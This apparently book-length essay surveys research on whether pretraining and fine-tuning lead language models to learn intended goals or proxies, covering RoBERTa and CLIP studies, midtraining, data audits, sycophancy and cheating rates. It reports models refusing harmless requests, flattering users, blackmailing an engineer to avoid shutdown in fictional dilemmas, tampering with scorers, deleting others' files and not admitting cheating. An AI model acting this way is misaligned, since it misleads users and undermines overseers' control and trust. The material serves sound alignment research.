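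The researchers did not test adding the same number of ordinary recordings, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from extra data alone. But more recordings of the original kind would have left the camera image and the instruction perfectly correlated, while the paper task included cases where the image alone did not determine the correct action. The paper task still did not rule out every proxy. A rule of putting paper in the basket when told to, and otherwise going by the camera image, would also have fitted all the recordings. The robot apparently learned to follow instructions more generally, perhaps because that was simpler than learning an exception for paper.

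## Whether internet-scale pretraining separates goals from proxies

The office robot's practice rooms never contain a green recycling bin, but the internet describes recycling bins of many colours, and blue bins that hold other things. A model pretrained on web text has therefore been trained on cases that distinguish "recycling bin" from "blue bin" before its training in the practice rooms begins. Some people hope that a large enough corpus contains cases that distinguish almost any two concepts, so that pretraining could break the correlation between them before developers give the system a goal.

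The argument about same-distribution data doesn't rule this out, because web text comes from a different distribution. Let $W$ be the web corpus and $D$ the data from the practice rooms. If both goals give every label in $D$ the same probability, then

$$\frac{P(H_R\mid W,D)}{P(H_P\mid W,D)}=\frac{P(H_R\mid W)}{P(H_P\mid W)}.$$

Training in the practice rooms still doesn't change the odds between the two goals, but pretraining on the corpus may already have changed them. For example, the corpus might teach a model that people who reward tidying usually care about a bin's purpose rather than its colour. Pretraining will help as hoped only if it gives the model the concept of a recycling bin and training in the practice rooms then selects that concept over colour.

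### Representing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested availability and selection separately. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a language model with the same design as BERT, on one million to one billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They also tested the public version, RoBERTa-base, which had trained on about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further on a small data set, to sort sentences into two classes.

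The training sentences fitted both a grammatical rule and a surface rule. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the", while every negative example had neither. The test sentences had one feature without the other. The researchers made 20 such tasks by pairing four grammatical features with five surface features, such as sentence length and capital letters. A model scored 1 if it always followed the grammatical rule, −1 if it always followed the surface rule and 0 if it favoured neither.

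To check whether each feature was available to the models, the researchers also gave them tasks in which only one feature predicted the class. Most models were nearly perfect at these, although two of the grammatical features required about 100 million words of pretraining. But when the training sentences fitted both rules, the models pretrained on a billion words or fewer mostly chose the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base consistently preferred the grammatical rule, though it still often chose the surface one.

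The researchers then replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with distinguishing cases that supported the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of distinguishing cases at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already winning in many tasks at 0% |

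Each training set had about 10,000 sentences, so 0.1% was only ten sentences.

These results partly support the hope. When the labels matched the presence of "the" perfectly, RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word and learned the grammatical rule. Nothing in the fine-tuning data favoured the grammatical rule, so the preference for it came from pretraining. Earlier training can therefore lead a model to learn another rule instead of a perfectly correlated proxy.

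But the results also show that breaking a correlation in pretraining is not enough. Ten million words of English contain many sentences that include "the" but have no main verb ending in "-ing". Models pretrained on that much text could represent both features, yet they still relied on the word "the". They also strongly favored capitalization over grammar, though ordinary text separates those too. The models needed far more text to learn which features matter than to learn the features themselves.

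The trend may not be due to the amount of text alone, because Warstadt and colleagues allowed smaller networks for the smaller corpora, and RoBERTa-base had also trained on news and other web pages.

### Learning from a few hundred exceptions

Ordinary fine-tuning data usually contain some cases that distinguish a goal from its proxies, and pretrained models can make unusually good use of them. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Tu, Lalwani and colleagues fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI and tested them on McCoy and colleagues' sentence pairs, which can share words without sharing meaning. They also fine-tuned the models to recognize paraphrases among Quora questions, then tested them on pairs in which swapping two words changes the meaning.

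| Model | Pretraining text | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | Accuracy on word-swapped questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 million parameters | None | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT, 110 million parameters | 16 GB | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT, 340 million parameters | 16 GB | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 160 GB | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 160 GB | 77.1% | 39.5% |

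Both larger networks and more pretraining improved accuracy on the misleading test pairs, partly because of the fine-tuning data. Among the 393,000 training pairs in MultiNLI are 727 in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first, yet the second does not follow. Tu and colleagues removed pairs like these, starting with those that shared the most words. Accuracy on the misleading test pairs fell until most of the pretrained models did no better than a model without pretraining. Removing equal numbers of random pairs did not have this effect. Pretraining had helped the models generalize from rare exceptions, but they still needed those exceptions in the fine-tuning data. This fits the suggestion that pretraining reduces the number of extra bits a complex rule needs.

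The 247 exceptions among the 364,000 pairs in the Quora data were too few. Word-swapped questions are also harder to learn from. When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, the models quickly reached 100% on the misleading sentence pairs but struggled to reach 90% on the word-swapped questions.

Adding data from related tasks raised the smaller BERT's score on the word-swapped questions from 36.1% to 45.9%. The gain shrank to about two points when the researchers removed the exceptions from the Quora data, but most of it remained when they removed the same number of random Quora pairs instead. So the added data helped mainly by making the exceptions more useful.

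The models also learned the misleading pairs later than the ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on misleading pairs kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped training when ordinary accuracy levelled off would have missed the later improvement on misleading pairs.

### Whether diversity teaches a rule or covers the test

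A model may do well on cases that seem unfamiliar because diverse pretraining taught it a general rule, or because the corpus included cases like those in the test. For instance, CLIP recognizes objects in sketches much better than ImageNet classifiers do, but its web training data includes many sketches.

The results in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* first seemed to suggest that CLIP had learned a general rule. The researchers removed 8.3 million training images that resembled the test sketches more closely than any ImageNet photograph did. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images still recognized 44.8% of the sketches. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to recognize about 14%.

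However, this removed a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembled one in the test, and it left many sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of the images in a similarly reduced collection were renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to assemble 57 million images, almost all photographs.

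CLIP models trained on these photographs recognized 17.8% of objects in renditions. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, keeping the total the same, the score rose to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed, going from 39.7% to 39.0%. On most tests with renditions, a model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate as one trained on an equally large random sample of web images. This ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, so collecting more photographs did not close the gap. However, models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, much as pretraining helped language models learn from exceptions.

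In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled the styles of the training images more precisely. They asked, for example, whether a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats would recognize sketches of dogs. They kept the training sets comparable in size and tested every model on sketches of the same objects.

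| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of other objects that were possible answers | 28.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

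Varied training images taught the models something general, since clip art and paintings improved their recognition of sketches they had never seen. But these other styles closed only about 43% of the gap between training on photographs and training on sketches of the tested objects.

Adding sketches to the training data could introduce a new proxy. If the data includes sketches of cats but not of dogs, "this is a sketch" becomes evidence for "cat", and the model may call a sketched dog a cat. Kempf and colleagues tested this explanation by using sketches of objects that were not possible answers, and accuracy rose by almost nine points.

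On Quickdraw, a collection of rough doodles, the models recognized 50.7% of doodles when training had included doodles of the same kind of object, but only 1.7% when it had not. Measurements inside the network suggest that it processed doodles through pathways largely separate from those it used for other styles, so what it had learned about dogs in other styles, for example, did little to help it recognize doodles of dogs.

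The web includes recycling bins of many colours, so partial generalization may be enough for the robot. It has much less data that distinguishes the two reporters Christiano and colleagues describe, one of which states what is true and the other what a person would conclude. Human writing includes many cases in which people discovered they had been wrong, but it can hardly include correct accounts of events that no person could detect.

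### What selects a concept in a pretrained language model

The models in the 2020 experiments had at most a few hundred million parameters. Current language models represent most of the concepts that developers might want as goals, so selecting among them has become the more pressing problem.

Fine-tuning can select a much broader rule than developers expect. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. The examples fit both a narrow rule, "use old names for birds", and a broad one, "answer as if it were the 19th century". The model adopted something close to the broad rule. When asked about matters unrelated to birds, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Pretraining had made the broad rule available to the model, which in this case made its answers worse.

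A model's state before narrow fine-tuning helps determine how far the effects of that training spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that behave badly in many settings after fine-tuning on narrow data. The models' internal activity on a test question before that fine-tuning could predict how well aligned their answers would be afterwards.

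Developers can try to influence which goal a model learns by adding documents near the end of pretraining, a step called midtraining. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) started with two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They trained one copy on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats that expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats fit both values, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy generalized.

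Li and colleagues also trained models on documents about their intended principles before a more serious test. In this test, an email agent learns that its company may replace it and has a chance to do harm to prevent this. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning on ordinary conversations cut the rate of misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model with 32 billion parameters, and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

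More fine-tuning data also helped. With up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, the second model came close to zero misbehaviour even without the documents. This suggests that more data of the same kind can improve behaviour in a new setting. This may be because the conversations included reasons as well as answers, so a larger collection could give more evidence about the intended principles.

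### How little conflicting data it takes

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust this kind of influence is. Models had to choose one of five ships for a trading voyage in a fictional world. They could be motivated to maximize profit (Coin) or to follow a charter of seven rules (Charter). The researchers trained models on documents about one motivation or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 choices where both motivations led to the same ship.

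The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters. After training on 190 million tokens (words and word fragments) of documents, it followed whichever motivation the documents described. In new cases where the two motivations conflicted, the Charter version chose the Charter's ship 90% of the time, and the Coin version chose the most profitable ship 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with choices that favoured the opposite motivation. The replacements contained fewer than 100,000 tokens. After this change, the Charter version followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the Coin version maximized profit only 46% of the time.

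A 2% share of the examples could do this because the other 98% were irrelevant to the choice between the motivations, and all the fine-tuning evidence that did distinguish them favored the same one. By the crossover formula, a calibrated Charter rule that fails in 2% of cases needs at least 0.14 extra bits per example, or about 1,160 bits over the whole set. If training followed the formula, the documents had given Charter a smaller advantage than that.

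This sensitivity is useful when the distinguishing cases are correct. The mouse trained from scratch in Cheese in the Corner still pursued the proxy after roughly 16,000 distinguishing mazes, whereas 164 examples changed the behaviour of a large pretrained model. But a few mistaken examples could be just as effective, which makes errors in post-training data more dangerous.

After the 2% of conflicting examples, the Charter version still recited the Charter's rules and endorsed them about as often as before in ordinary conversation. Only its choices of ship showed the change. It had also become more sensitive to price, following the Charter much less often as the Charter's ship became more expensive.

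Baines and colleagues found a similar gap when the fine-tuning examples all favoured the Charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. The models learned those five rules fully, with or without the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had trained on the documents and 19% if it had not. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of those two rules in the documents with general descriptions. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* also reports that, after Gemini 3 Flash had trained on documents about its intended traits, chats demonstrating the traits were effective in making them hold in unfamiliar situations.

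The training method also mattered. In another model, the Charter documents raised the share of Charter choices by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task. When allowed to reason in writing, the model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the most profitable ship anyway.

Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of leading AI companies. Also, because the setting is fictional, the documents stand in for what a model would normally learn throughout pretraining, and what it learns that way may be harder to override.

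### Whether larger models choose differently

Model size did make a difference in the ship experiments. Documents had no effect on the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model in any amount tested, up to 50 million tokens, but they steered the models with 12 billion parameters or more. They could steer a larger model towards either motivation, so size increased the influence of earlier training without favouring one goal. The larger models could also still be affected by small amounts of conflicting data.

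Other comparisons give little sign of a reliable benefit. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of examples contained a misleading pattern, such as an irrelevant date in the correct answer. They trained 162 models and found inconclusive evidence that larger ones were more robust. They measured accuracy on the task, which doesn't directly show which rule a model adopted. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that stronger misleading correlations made models worse at recalling facts and at admitting ignorance, and that increasing model size from 100 million to a billion parameters did not reduce the harm.

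Averages can also hide how models of different sizes generalize. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small language models trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. Their training data fit both a rule based on grammatical structure and a simpler one based on word order. On test sentences that distinguished the rules, models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero. The extra layers made the models more consistent, and they usually followed the grammatical rule, but some random seeds still led deeper models to the word-order rule.

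## Audits and retraining of language assistants

When researchers trained models to choose ships or cheeses, they wrote the competing rules themselves and knew which examples distinguished them. Developers of a real assistant have no list of competing rules. They assemble post-training data from many collections, each meant to teach one thing, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. The collections also differ in wording, layout and subject, and *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn from these accidental differences too. For example, if the prompts in a coding collection happen to use formal English, a model may treat formal English as a request for code.

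Some of the resulting mistakes are strange. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answers that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. When a user told Claude Opus 4.5 about accidentally locking a son in his room while his friend cried, the model mistook the message for a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey. Both models were able to respond properly, but they used a behaviour that would have been appropriate in another context.

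### Searching for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to find a model's failures without access to its internal workings. An auditor describes a failure in words, such as contradicting a user who is right. The tool also needs a list of features that a prompt might have, such as being about cars or demanding a yes-or-no answer. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features. The audited model answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.

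SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature $a$ a weight of

$$w(a)=\sum_{j:\,a\in A_j}s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the score of the $j$-th prompt it has kept and $A_j$ is that prompt's set of features. A feature that appears in two such prompts, with scores of 90 and 70, gets a weight of 160, and the next round is more likely to use it. The search therefore concentrates on cases where the model does badly, as regret-based level selection did with mazes, but it only looks for these cases and doesn't train on them.

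The table gives some of the results. Each figure is the percentage of a search's 75 final prompts that produced the failure.

| Model | Needless code | Ignoring distress or other needs | Unwarranted contradiction | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 91 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 63 | 23 | 100 |
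| Gemini 3 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 13 |

The searches were designed to find prompts that cause failures, so these rates don't measure how often the assistants fail in ordinary use. The searches also left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its assistant. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

The failures were repeatable, though. The researchers reworded each of the top 45 prompts from a search in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, except for mathematical failures, which were rare throughout. But some small changes in wording made a large difference. Haiku rejected the sum in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" and of "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never for "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The researchers found no clear pattern in the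 wording to explain this.

### Tracing a behaviour to its data

The makers of those commercial models do not publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, a model whose training data the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released in full. They focused on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A tool called TURF has a language model write ten short descriptions of every prompt in the data and ten of every answer, then groups similar prompt descriptions. Given a faulty answer, TURF identifies the feature that makes it faulty, finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers most similar to that feature, and counts how often each kind of prompt came with them.

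Tülu 3 often wrote code when a prompt used elaborate language, even if nobody had asked for code. Of the 1,000 descriptions most similar to "provides extensive code examples", 831 belonged to answers to prompts with highly formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding collection.

Another correlation made the model worse at mathematics. One collection of mathematical problems, which made up 6.8% of the fine-tuning data, used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematical collections. In the same collection, 65% of the answers used SymPy, a Python package. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these answers it may invent the package's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to problems from a different set without changing their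 meaning, the model's use of SymPy rose by half and its accuracy fell. The effect persisted after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematical problems.

### Teaching a model to reject true facts

A high count in TURF means only that a feature and a behaviour occur together in the data. To test whether the data cause the behaviour, the researchers changed the data and trained new models.

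Tülu 3's data include about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to challenge mistaken users. About 250 of them ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers correct the mistake. After training, the model also rejected true claims in questions of this form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of these corrections and different numbers of added examples in which the model accepted a true invention. They then measured how often each model rejected true inventions. Models made this error less often when trained on fewer corrections or more of the added examples. All of the models still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so the added examples did not eliminate the intended behaviour. Removing the rest of the 11,000 prompts also made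 wrongful rejections less common, which suggests that the model's tendency to contradict users came partly from examples unrelated to inventions.

Two rules fit all 250 corrections: "reject the claim if it is false" and "reject any claim of this form". They need not be exactly tied, though, because a model that is unsure of some facts will fit the corrections slightly better with the blanket rule. Suppose that the rule based on truth gives each correction a probability of 95%, while the blanket rule gives it 99%. Together, the 250 corrections then favour the blanket rule by

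$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^{250}\approx 30{,}000$$

to 1. An accepted true fact is much stronger evidence in the other direction. If the rule based on truth gives acceptance a probability of 95% and the blanket rule gives it 1%, each such example favours the rule based on truth by 95 to 1, and three of them outweigh all 250 corrections. These probabilities are invented, and fine-tuning need not follow them, but they show how more examples of one kind could make a proxy stronger while a few of another kind correct it.

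### Three sizes of Tülu 3

Ai2 trained Tülu 3 in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using the same fine-tuning data and similar later training, so comparing these versions tests the effect of size better than most comparisons of finished models. Murray and colleagues chose correlations in the data between an irrelevant feature and a behaviour, then measured how much the feature changed each model's behaviour. For instance, the models had learned from the data to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian, so the researchers asked the same questions in English and Malay and compared how often the answers were short.

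The comparison covered three correlations. The other two were between the phrase "Write a Python function" and giving code without any introduction, and between a story about a character and a particular format for mathematical solutions. Models of all three sizes had learned all three correlations. The smallest model followed them most consistently, but there was no other obvious pattern. With so few correlations and only one trained model of each size, the comparison cannot rule out a modest benefit from scale. However, it is evidence against the idea that multiplying the parameters by 50 is enough to make a model ignore accidental patterns in its fine-tuning data.

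After supervised fine-tuning, Ai2 trained Tülu 3 on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check. In the 8-billion-parameter model, these later stages generally did not remove the learned correlations either. They strengthened some and weakened others, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which would happen.

### Agreeing with the user

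Tülu 3's collection of corrections was partly meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy was one of the first failures that seemed to grow with model size. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave models a short biography of an invented user and then asked a question about politics, philosophy or research on language models. Larger models were more likely to give the answer the user would favour. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so more than 90% of the time on the philosophy and research questions. Models showed this pattern before any reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that training did not remove it.

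*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trend in Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy rose by about 20 percentage points between the versions with 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10 between 62 and 540 billion. Models that correctly rejected an obviously wrong sum when the user gave no opinion often accepted it when the user agreed with it.

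One plausible explanation is that a larger model is better at inferring what a given person thinks. In ordinary text, opinions usually fit the person who expresses them, so inferring opinions from a biography helps a model predict the text. A more capable model would then follow the proxy "say what this user believes" more easily, much as a human simulator depends on a good model of the human.

To reduce sycophancy, Wei and colleagues added training data in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the truth. They took statements already labelled true or false in public data sets and attached each to an invented user who agreed or disagreed at random, so a model that copied the user would often be wrong. They left out statements that the model could not already classify correctly, because it could not have learned to follow the truth from those. Brief fine-tuning on the rest reduced sycophancy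 on opinion questions and false sums, although neither appeared in the new data. In Tülu 3's invention questions, by contrast, the user's premise was always false, and the model learned to disagree with the user instead.

In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist later repeated part of the test by Perez and colleagues on OpenAI's models. Models with no post-training showed little or no sycophancy, while some of the company's post-trained models showed a good deal. The increase in sycophancy with model size that Perez and colleagues found therefore depends on something besides the number of parameters, perhaps the pretraining data.

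Human feedback can also reward the proxy directly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people comparing two answers were more likely to prefer one that matched their own views, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. When this happens, more feedback of the same kind adds evidence that the goal is to agree with the user.

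Targeted retraining still seems to work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure. The paper gives sycophancy as an example of a failure that public benchmarks can measure. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. But sycophancy has not disappeared from all assistants. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, gave Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a sycophancy score of 17.0%.

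### Demonstrations and reasons

Retraining can also improve a test score without fixing the wider problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's models behaved in fictional dilemmas where harming someone would help them achieve a goal. In one, a model can avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer about an affair. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

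The team traces the misbehaviour mainly to a gap in the training data. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, such as email. The model did have tools in the dilemmas, and Kutasov and colleagues think it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in dramatic stories. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

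Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 new dilemmas similar to those in the test, keeping only answers in which the model resisted temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated answers to the same kind of dilemma with added instructions encouraging the model to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training. Finally, they tried training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and asked the model for advice.

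| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount, in millions of tokens | Average misbehaviour on three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good actions | about 30 | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users, with carefully revised answers | 3 | about 1% |

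The model trained on advice did as well as the best of the others with about one twenty-eighth of the data, although it had never practised resisting temptation itself. It also did best on a separate automated audit covering many other situations. Training on the dilemmas that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits, and could keep the test from detecting a problem it was meant to detect.

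The advice was effective because of how the answers were revised, not because it differed from the test. Claude drafted each answer and then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Good actions alone fit many rules, including "don't do this particular thing", and the reasons for those actions help determine which rule the model learns. Lampinen and colleagues found that written explanations had the same effect in their experiments on agents.

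Training on documents about the constitution and fiction about AI characters who behave well also generalized. In one experiment, it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and none was written with blackmail in mind. The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' experiment, documents determined which value a model learned from chats about cheese.

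A change to the reinforcement learning also helped. The team added tool descriptions to existing training conversations and varied the system prompts more, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, yet the rate of misbehaviour on the dilemmas fell noticeably faster than with the original conversations. The changes may have weakened a link between behaving well and being in a plain chat.

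Kutasov and colleagues did most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They have since used the methods on every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards and report improvements, but say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at different scales.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at the same company, was more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also warns that audits based on what a model writes may become less reliable, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. If so, an auditor who reads a model's explanation of a good action may learn less about the rule behind it.

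### Comparing released models

Audits of the newest models cover many models of different ability, so they might seem an easier way to study scale. Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's site with others that Faisal (2026) took from that site for *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

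| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with public weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat least, but this doesn't show that size reduces cheating. Companies generally don't say how many parameters these models have, and, as with the CLIP models, size is not the only difference between them. Suppose a larger model cheats in 5% of runs and a smaller one in 10%. These scores would be the same whether size had halved the rate or had raised it to 15% before better post-training brought it down to 5%.

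Developers also retrain their models in response to failures. The cheating rate fell from 14.1% in Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% in Opus 5.5, but a change in size, new training data or a deliberate effort to stop cheating could have caused the drop. Among the Claude 4.5 models in Murray and colleagues' audit, Opus, the largest of the three, refused far fewer harmless requests than Haiku, the smallest, but produced needless code slightly more often. These differences may not be due to size either, because Anthropic may have given the models different post-training.

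Chance accounts for some of the differences as well. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and that interval nearly reaches the scores of GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between those models and Grok 4.7 is much too large to be chance, but it doesn't show the cause.

A company's newer models do not always cheat less than its older ones. Britain's AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tests and looked for forbidden shortcuts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

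Investigators also cannot tell from a cheating rate what an agent has learned. The agent may have learned to pursue high scores because scores and good work went together in training, which would be goal misgeneralization. Or its training may have rewarded cheating that nobody noticed, which would be specification gaming. Asking the agent is unreliable, since the models in AISI's tests did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Investigators would need the training records to see whether cheating had earned rewards.
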